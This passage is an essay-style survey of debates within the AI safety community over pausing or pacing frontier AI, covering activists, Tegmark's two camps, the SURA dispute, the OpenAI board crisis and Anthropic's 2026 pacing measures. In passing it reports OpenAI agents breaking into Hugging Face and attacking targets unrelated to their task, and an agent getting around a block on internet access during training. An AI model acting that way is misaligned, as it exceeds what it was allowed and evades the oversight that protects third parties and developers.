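Elmore has broken with Yudkowsky too. Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* records that she blocked him on social media. She says his public behaviour alienates the people her group needs to reach. She objects more strongly to his old plan for MIRI to build an AI and carry out a pivotal act, which she regards as an attempted coup because it would have changed the world without asking anyone. Shapira answers that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the project advanced, and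 that his proposal for the AI's goals already allowed for human consent. Elmore sees no evidence that he would have asked.

A different kind of split came in April 2025, when former Epoch AI researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI companies could train and test their systems. Epoch studies trends in AI and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Critics objected that people with a background in safety-funded research were using their expertise to speed up AI. The founders replied that full automation would make everyone far richer.

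One of the founders later complained that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a traitor. He thought that the case for slowing down rested on doubtful assumptions, but that many effective altruists now treated it as part of their identity. Another effective altruist thought the insult was unreasonable and said the person who made it did not speak for the movement.

His complaint seems to contradict that of slowdown advocates, who felt that the same movement treated them as fringe. Both complaints could be accurate, because people can want AI to advance more slowly and disapprove of anyone who speeds it up, yet still be embarrassed by colleagues who join protests.

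### Civil disobedience, hunger strikes and threats

Campaigners who want a halt disagree about how far to go in demanding one. PauseAI keeps its protests within the law, while Stop AI does not. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, The Verge reported. Guido Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop its work. Michaël Trazzi asked Google DeepMind only to promise publicly that it would stop developing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same.

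A hunger strike is good evidence that the striker is sincere, which matters when opponents say that talk of extinction is marketing. But it gives no new information about the danger itself, and a company that yielded to one striker would encourage others with different demands.

In November 2025, Stop AI announced that one of its members had assaulted another and had renounced non-violence. The group said it had denied him access to its funds, told the police and warned the security staff of AI companies. Wired reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI acted before the member could harm anyone at a company, but the case gives some support to the fear that talk of imminent extinction could lead someone to violence.

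### Tegmark's two camps

Politicians and others kept asking Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whether he was for accelerating or decelerating, and he wanted to replace that question. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people who say they care about AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because it considers superintelligence inevitable and would rather its own company or country built it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because it expects the result to be uncontrollable or tyrannical.

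Tegmark observes that members of both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He offered the 2025 superintelligence statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. He adds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

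Readers disagreed about whether naming the camps would help. Some welcomed the end of an alliance between people trying to do opposite things. One moderate critic accepted that the disagreement was real but disliked being asked to pick a side. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate reply, called the framing counterproductive. Camp B is itself divided between people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. Several commenters thought this difference hardly mattered for now, because both groups want the same moratorium and could argue about the rest afterwards.

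A more serious objection came from people who fitted neither camp. One commenter in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* wanted governments to try to coordinate worldwide, and wanted safety research in case they failed. The commenter also thought that a fairly responsible company shouldn't stop alone. Tegmark's two questions, whether racing is desirable and what to do if others race anyway, have separate answers, because someone can consider the race a disaster and still prefer that the most careful competitor stays in it.

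Another commenter proposed a third group that would fund both alignment research and efforts to stop the race. A critic called this group "fake", arguing that nearly everyone who claimed to belong to it was really helping the race. Others replied that people can sincerely hold a mistaken view. The critic gave no count of such people, and the accusation is hard to test because sincere and insincere members might do the same job.

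A reader who leaned towards Camp A complained that Yudkowsky calls for a treaty without explaining how to get one while Russia is at war and China threatens Taiwan, and asked why rationalists put so little effort into practical politics. Someone involved in the community's early political work blamed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had backed that work. His support became a liability when FTX collapsed in 2022, and this person attributed the community's political silence between 2022 and 2024 more to that collapse than to any principle.

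### Should a careful company stop alone?

The largest argument of late 2026 was about whether to stop unilaterally, a question that Tegmark's camps left out. Scott Alexander, whose summary of the 2023 pause debate had covered both sides, criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By his definition, which Zvi quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, SURA means that a company that understands the danger must stop even if its rivals continue, its worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and a worried country should restrict AI even if others don't.

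Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail. He thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, his name for everything people might do without a pause. In his view, Plan C goes better if the leading companies employ people who care about alignment, because if those people quit and their companies stop, less careful companies will build superintelligence instead.

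An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on a person's estimate of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide pause, and a 90% chance of survival if it happens. Suppose also that a SURA campaign would double the chance of a pause to 20%, but cut the chance of surviving without a pause by a fifth.

| Chance of survival without a pause | Overall, no campaign | Overall, with the campaign |
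|---|---|---|
| 50%, cut to 40% by the campaign | 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 54% | 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 50% |
| 5%, cut to 4% by the campaign | 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5% | 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 21.2% |

The first person should oppose the campaign and the second should join it, even though both want the same pause and agree about what the campaign would achieve. The second has little to lose if Plan C gets worse. This fits Alexander's claim, as Zvi summarizes it, that SURA makes sense mainly for people who think alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least in a race.

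Zvi rejects the calculation as a starting point. He thinks helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, so anyone who continues needs a very good reason. He also thinks people who resign from leading companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. But he concedes that the practical differences between him and Alexander are smaller than they look.

Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops trying to make its models more capable and moves those researchers to alignment and products. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, invites others to join, and resumes training if they don't. This pause would sacrifice much less of Plan C, because the company would keep its staff and could resume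 competing.

Irving doubts that it would be even easier for a company to promise to pause if its rivals do. To keep that promise, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His own proposal has the same difficulty, because the company must also judge when a pause has failed to persuade others and it should resume training.

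Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, objects to Alexander's Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the view of an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants his own side to dominate. Buterin argues that Alexander's version sounds wiser and more reluctant, but that both would have the good people build dangerous AI as fast as possible to gain more time before the bad people catch up. He thinks Bay Area intellectuals have turned from seeking broad coalitions to trusting small ones.

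Alexander answered that his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause agreed among the most careful companies. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply, which corrects an important omission because the entrepreneur's plan has neither step. Buterin's comparison still applies if both kinds of agreement fail, and Alexander expects the worldwide one to fail.

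The argument was heated, but the participants did not break off contact with each other. Buterin counts Alexander among his top five heroes. Pace feels "deep distaste" for Alexander's position but worries about outnumbering him, because he doesn't want to win by the number of replies.

### How large are the camps?

The evidence on how many people belong to each camp is poor. Aaronson's impression in 2022 was that Reform included a large share of safety researchers in universities and companies. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* placed "the bulk of EA" in Camp A and had largely stopped identifying as an effective altruist for that reason. The contributor was more confident that most of the movement's money, power and influence supported Camp A, which could be true even if most members belonged to Camp B.

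Signatures are a flawed measure too. Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark he would sign the superintelligence statement if he weren't afraid for his career. A commenter who works at OpenAI replied that signing wouldn't harm anyone's career there, but declined to sign because the wording was too vague to become a good law. So the people who haven't signed include some who agree with the statement and some who favour a different kind of regulation.

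LessWrong readers seem to sympathise with pausing, judging by the scores they give posts. Irving's defence of unilateral pauses scored 438 points, and Katja Grace's post in favour of stopping scored 398. A user called wolajacy scored 10 with a post against pausing. But Pace's criticism of Alexander scored only 9, so a low score needn't mean that readers disagreed. The site also gives some users' votes more weight than others', and its readers are only part of the community.

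### Grace's disagreements with the people around her

Grace only tentatively supported slowing AI in 2022. By November 2026 she was much firmer, and disagreed with many of the people around her. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) starts with their fear of excessive regulation. She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping too much. Badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident, and she thinks the harm from that is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

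How persuasive this argument is depends, as with any delay, on the size of the risk and on whose lives count. But bad rules can do worse than slow AI down. The OpenAI employee who wouldn't sign Tegmark's statement feared that a prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret, where outsiders couldn't check its safety. Grace says only that mistakes would "very often" cause delay, which allows for this exception but doesn't address it.

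Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and she sees no reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a later society.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever* *have*, gives the best case for the opposite view. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and they do so partly because everyone else does. A pause would break that momentum, and frightened investors might not come back. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. wolajacy considers a future without superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, since everyone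 alive would eventually die.

The argument about investors is plausible, but it supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If chips kept improving, building the same system would become cheaper every year, and a later generation would need less enthusiasm from investors to start again. Still, the American ban on strep A vaccine trials, Grace's own example from 2022, lasted about three decades, and an AI halt of that length would last the rest of an old person's life.

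Her third disagreement is about the public, which she says some people treat as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous. Both sides had some evidence from an event two months earlier, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in a series of posts warning about AI. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the posts had 173 million views by late September, and that one polling firm found AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the previous year. Many lawmakers called for regulation.

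A hostile campaign followed almost immediately. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the left. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. He traces much of the activity to accounts connected with the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, although their posting at the same time doesn't prove they coordinated. The attackers came from outside the AI risk community, and many had made similar arguments before. But Johnston finds that their arguments have influenced several politicians, the kind of polarisation the community's more cautious members had feared.

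## Can someone build advanced AI and also want it slowed?

Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He decided that neither company was acting responsibly and resigned before his stock options vested, as Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Ten months earlier, Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%, had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Both men feared what the companies were building, but they disagreed about what a worried person can achieve by helping to build it.

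### The argument for working inside

Scott Alexander pointed out how odd this arrangement was in an August 2022 essay, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio. He imagined a "broader fossil fuel community" in which people from Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that in AI, work on making systems more powerful was about as hard to distinguish from work on making them safe. He still gave reasons for not fighting the AI companies, and by 2026 he was a prominent defender of staying inside them.

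The comparison is a little unfair to safety researchers, because a researcher at an AI company can change how its models behave, while nobody at an oil company can make petrol burn without releasing carbon dioxide. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* extends the comparison and asks for AI's version of people who develop alternative energy. They would want long-term progress but refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable. The post questions whether building AGI is the best way to cure diseases or settle space, when people could work on those problems directly.

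In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he founded an AI company. He argues that the danger of AI depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Because many companies can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful one can reduce the total risk by publishing its safety methods and making caution attractive to employees and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

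Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could therefore set an example from second place. He also thinks that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, so everyone may be worse off if rivals copy both Anthropic's caution and its speed.

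Staying in second place on purpose would be difficult when the leading companies are only months apart. A company that eased off might soon be fourth, with less money and fewer good researchers. But every competitor can make the same argument, as Vitalik Buterin points out using a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks that racing ahead because one is the responsible party fails this test, since any company can believe that about itself.

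Carlsmith makes a more modest case for his own job. He helps to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that describes how it should behave. When he announced the move in November 2025, he thought, with some uncertainty, that it might be the most useful thing he could do for safety. He still considered the danger substantial and supported restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, March 2026) lists three things that safe development requires: better safety methods, the ability to judge how risky a system is, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety demands it. Someone who believes this can, without contradiction, work on safety methods at a company and hope that governments will impose the restraint.

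### The argument against

The most direct objection is that safety work helps a company sell its models, and the sales pay for more powerful ones. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and a better product. How much an employee speeds up AI development depends heavily on the job. Coxon's work on pretraining made models more capable, while Carlsmith's work affects capabilities less directly.

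People who defend working inside AI companies often say that if they left, someone less careful would replace them. But being easy to replace also reduces the value of staying. A pretraining researcher who is easy to replace barely slows the company down by resigning. For the same reason, a safety researcher who is easy to replace barely makes it safer by staying. The argument for staying is therefore strongest for people with rare skills who work on safety. Zvi makes a related point about Alexander's claim that quitting hurts humanity's chances if no pause comes. He thinks the claim could be true if all the worried employees left, without being true of any one of them.

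Respected employees may also make a company look safer than it is. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the AI alignment community, argues that for years its members were unwilling to challenge powerful institutions and rarely criticised AGI companies. Friendship and shared employers probably contributed, though people who hoped to influence the companies also had an honest reason to be tactful.

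The objection about money is the easiest of these to examine. Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* he promises to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving the company or seeing its shares lose value. He acknowledges that some risk of distorted incentives remains. A commenter asked why he was comfortable taking the shares when his job might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The commenter is right that refusing them would be a simple precaution, because people are bad at noticing their own biases and Carlsmith's promise relies on him noticing his. Refusing the shares would still leave some pressure, since he would have a salary, colleagues and a reputation tied to the company.

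### What happened when people tried to control a company

Amodei led research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Many accounts describe their departure as a protest over safety and OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the deal was the reason and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own.

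In 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude model, partly because it feared starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Someone who favours staying in the lead could conclude that restraint by one company achieves little. A critic could point out that Anthropic then joined the race it had hoped to avoid.

OpenAI's board had more formal power than any employee. OpenAI was a non-profit with a company beneath it, and its directors had a duty to humanity before investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. A third, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and helped lead its research on controlling superintelligence. Accelerationists quickly blamed the decels. More than 700 of about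 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days.

Those involved disagree about whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, wrote that the directors had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. According to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint.

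These accounts are largely compatible. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive says about safety has a safety problem, even if everyone agrees on how fast to develop AI. But there is little public evidence that the directors acted to slow AI down, so the popular story of a decel coup is probably wrong. The episode is better evidence that a board can do little with its formal power when staff and investors oppose it. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal endangered the sale. Reuters reported at the time that the directors also approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he declined.

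Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

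The change fits Alexander's view that a careful company does little good by stopping while others continue. It also removed most of the promise's value, because the leading companies are so close together that Anthropic might never have a lead large enough to make it pause. Anyone who had joined because the company promised to stop if it wasn't ready now had less reason to stay.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

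In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 AI workers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to control AI research and ensure that it was safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Signing let employees ask for a slowdown without giving up their jobs or their influence over the models.

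The companies also paused some work voluntarily. In August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training, and the company said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of these pauses followed particular failures or warnings, and each company decided for itself when to resume. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*.

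Coxon resigned during this period, on 8 September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware points out that he released no documents and described no specific attack or hidden failure, so his posts gave outsiders little new evidence about the technology. They did show that someone who had worked on the core of both companies' models thought neither company was careful enough and would give up money to say so.

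Coxon also claimed that his fear was widespread in the industry, which was harder for the companies to dismiss as one man's opinion. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, publicly asked Amodei whether he agreed with Coxon that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Alaska Native News' *Hit the Brakes*. Amodei had earlier estimated the danger at 25%, without saying how much of that was extinction.

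### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

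He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so that they could check how it trained its models as well as how the finished models behaved. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did.

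Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Katja Grace similarly concedes that a limited delay may be worth most when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind.

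It is only a partial answer to the campaigners of 2023, who also wanted time to write rules and build institutions. Those tasks did not require better models. For example, companies could have let in outside evaluators three years earlier, and would by now know how much access evaluators need.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased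 model to build the next one. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called the fears "made up". A slowdown would cost Nvidia a lot of money, so Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell chips and argue that change will be gradual, are a better source of arguments for his view.

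Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to contain China. So within days, the two governments whose agreement Amodei most needed had both turned him down. On 29 September, however, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

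### How far is pacing from a halt?

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On 30 November he announced the steps Anthropic had taken so far to pace its work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

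Anthropic also began a trial of what Amodei calls a speed limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to make later ones more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security research. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, and to let officials block the training or use of models that fail safety standards. The table compares these measures with two proposals that go further.

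| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's speed limit | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | The same, after a large gain in ability | 60–90 days per model, or longer if a regulator decides | Companies at or near the frontier |
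| Amodei's proposed safety standards | Training or use of a model that fails them | Until it meets them | Companies at or near the frontier |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | Until talks with China succeed or fail, then a slowdown | The United States first |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Possibly decades | Every country that joins |

The power to block unsafe models is the part of Amodei's plan closest to a halt, because a regulator could stop every company if none could meet the standards. But when nobody knows whether a model is safe, MIRI's treaty keeps the training illegal until experts are confident, while Amodei's plan lets it go ahead unless officials find a reason to stop it.

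Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead over a rival is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. The proposed law's four waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between eight and twelve months, about the whole American lead, if Chinese companies did not wait as well. The actual loss would be smaller, since companies could continue other work during each wait.

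Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

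Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. In an exchange that Zvi quotes, Alexander gives a very well-executed version of his Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Neither can point to a similar problem that researchers have solved, so they base their estimates mostly on how hard they think alignment is.

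Other advocates of halting reject pacing altogether. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that slowing down on the way to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). "Nothing" is too strong, because a slower approach would reduce the danger if researchers used the time to learn how to control such a system. Miotti would be right if researchers could never learn how, or if companies built the system before they did.

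Zvi makes a more careful criticism. Amodei says that stopping AI is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. Zvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave only the other two reasons.

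Anthropic's delay is much milder than the unilateral pause Irving proposed, because the company postponed one training run and continued smaller-scale research. Its rivals have not obviously slowed in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

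The outside evaluators have made more progress. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access at Anthropic as employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, and OpenAI has let in some evaluators too. Zvi welcomes this but says neither company has given the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Outside access might also answer people who say they must work for an AI company to study the best models, because a worried researcher with the same access as employees could do much of that work without helping to make the models more powerful.

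### Are the leading companies protecting themselves?

Opponents of pacing suspect that the leading companies want to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, told his followers that incumbents with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then shut out everyone else. Tom's Hardware raises a similar suspicion about Chinese competitors, though it concedes that a plot to exclude them is speculation. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese ones that anybody can download, and most cost less than the leading Western models.

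Others see a sales pitch. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's September essay. The shares rose 5% on the day he announced the delay, so waiting six weeks did not obviously cost investors anything. But the same essay described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it had written with Claude's help. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell, so investors may have cared more about the software replacement than the delay.

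Amodei worked on AI safety in 2016 and called for global coordination in 2019, before Anthropic existed. This is evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to help his company. Sincere people can still propose rules that benefit them, so the proposals should be judged by their likely effects.

Le Pogam's complaint doesn't fit the speed limit well, because Amodei's rules would exempt most start-ups by applying only to companies at or near the frontier, and a mandatory wait would give followers time to catch up. The suspicion about China is more plausible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. These measures would directly hurt the makers of cheap Chinese models, but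 they would also make it less risky for the United States to slow down, which is Amodei's stated reason for them. Because the policy would serve both purposes, it is weak evidence of his motives.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei would limit their power with clear procedures and keep states free to pass stricter laws. Companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. These measures are sensible limits on favouritism but do less to address weak enforcement. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use. He worries that any company could satisfy a law on paper this way.

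## How have these beliefs changed people's lives?

Jacob Coxon gave up a job because of what he expected AI to do, and Joe Carlsmith took one for much the same reason. Beliefs about AI have also changed how some people save for old age, how well they sleep and whether they have children. The best evidence comes from named people describing their own lives. Claims about unnamed colleagues are often more dramatic but much harder to check.

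### Six researchers and their pensions

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how likely they thought a catastrophe was and whether the danger had changed what they did with their money. The table is based on a report about the interviews by imerazante.gr, a Greek news site.

| Person | Estimate | Saving for retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in as much as he can |
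| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans much as he would have anyway |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% for extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% for extinction within ten years | Has stopped |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% for catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades | Saves more |
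| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | No figure, but thinks extinction possible | Has changed nothing |

The two people with the highest estimates both save money. Yampolskiy saves because a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would prefer not to be poor if humanity survives. He can afford to save because he is fairly well off and avoids luxuries. He won't invest directly in the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz also wants to be ready in case he reaches old age, and says that savings give him and his family security. He has made some investments based on what he expects from AI, and reports that they have done well.

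Gleave saves more because he fears that superintelligent AI could eliminate many jobs, perhaps including his own. About half of his investments are in funds that track the world's stock markets. He also owns shares in companies that supply the AI industry, such as the data-centre operator CoreWeave and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. These shares are a kind of insurance against unemployment, because they will probably have risen if AI takes his job. If AI turns out not to matter much, he will lose money on them but have many years of earnings to make up the loss. No investment would help him in an extinction.

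Kirsch thinks a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years if governments and companies don't take adequate precautions. The pandemic killed well under 1% of the world's people, so nearly everyone would survive a disaster of that size and still need a pension. He understands why some researchers stop saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is very uncertain and people can still influence it.

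Soares discussed his own retirement savings in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, published on 21 October 2026. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He added that he had a 401(k), an American workplace pension, from his time at Google but hadn't paid into it for a decade. The first statement is better evidence that he has chosen not to save, because Americans generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. Krueger's answer is less definite, because someone who spends no time planning for retirement may still have savings.

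### Why the estimate is a poor guide to behaviour

The estimates in the table cover different periods, which makes some of the contrasts look larger than they are. Yampolskiy's 99.9% covers a century and Soares's 50% covers ten years. If the danger were the same every year, the two figures would imply almost identical yearly risks:

Yampolskiy: 1 − 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 6.7%

Soares: 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

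At that rate, humanity would have about a 25% chance of surviving another 20 years. This only roughly matches Soares's estimate, because he said "over" 50% and Yampolskiy may expect most of the danger to come early. Yampolskiy's figure sounds much closer to certainty than Soares's, but the two men could have the same expectations about the next two decades, even though Yampolskiy pays in as much as he can and Soares pays in nothing.

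People with identical expectations can also have good reasons to save different amounts. Suppose someone has a fixed sum to divide between the years before retirement and an equal number of years after it. The money earns no interest, and the person cares only about their own spending. If *s* is the chance of being alive to spend the savings, and *γ* is the coefficient of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner used in their model, the best share to save is

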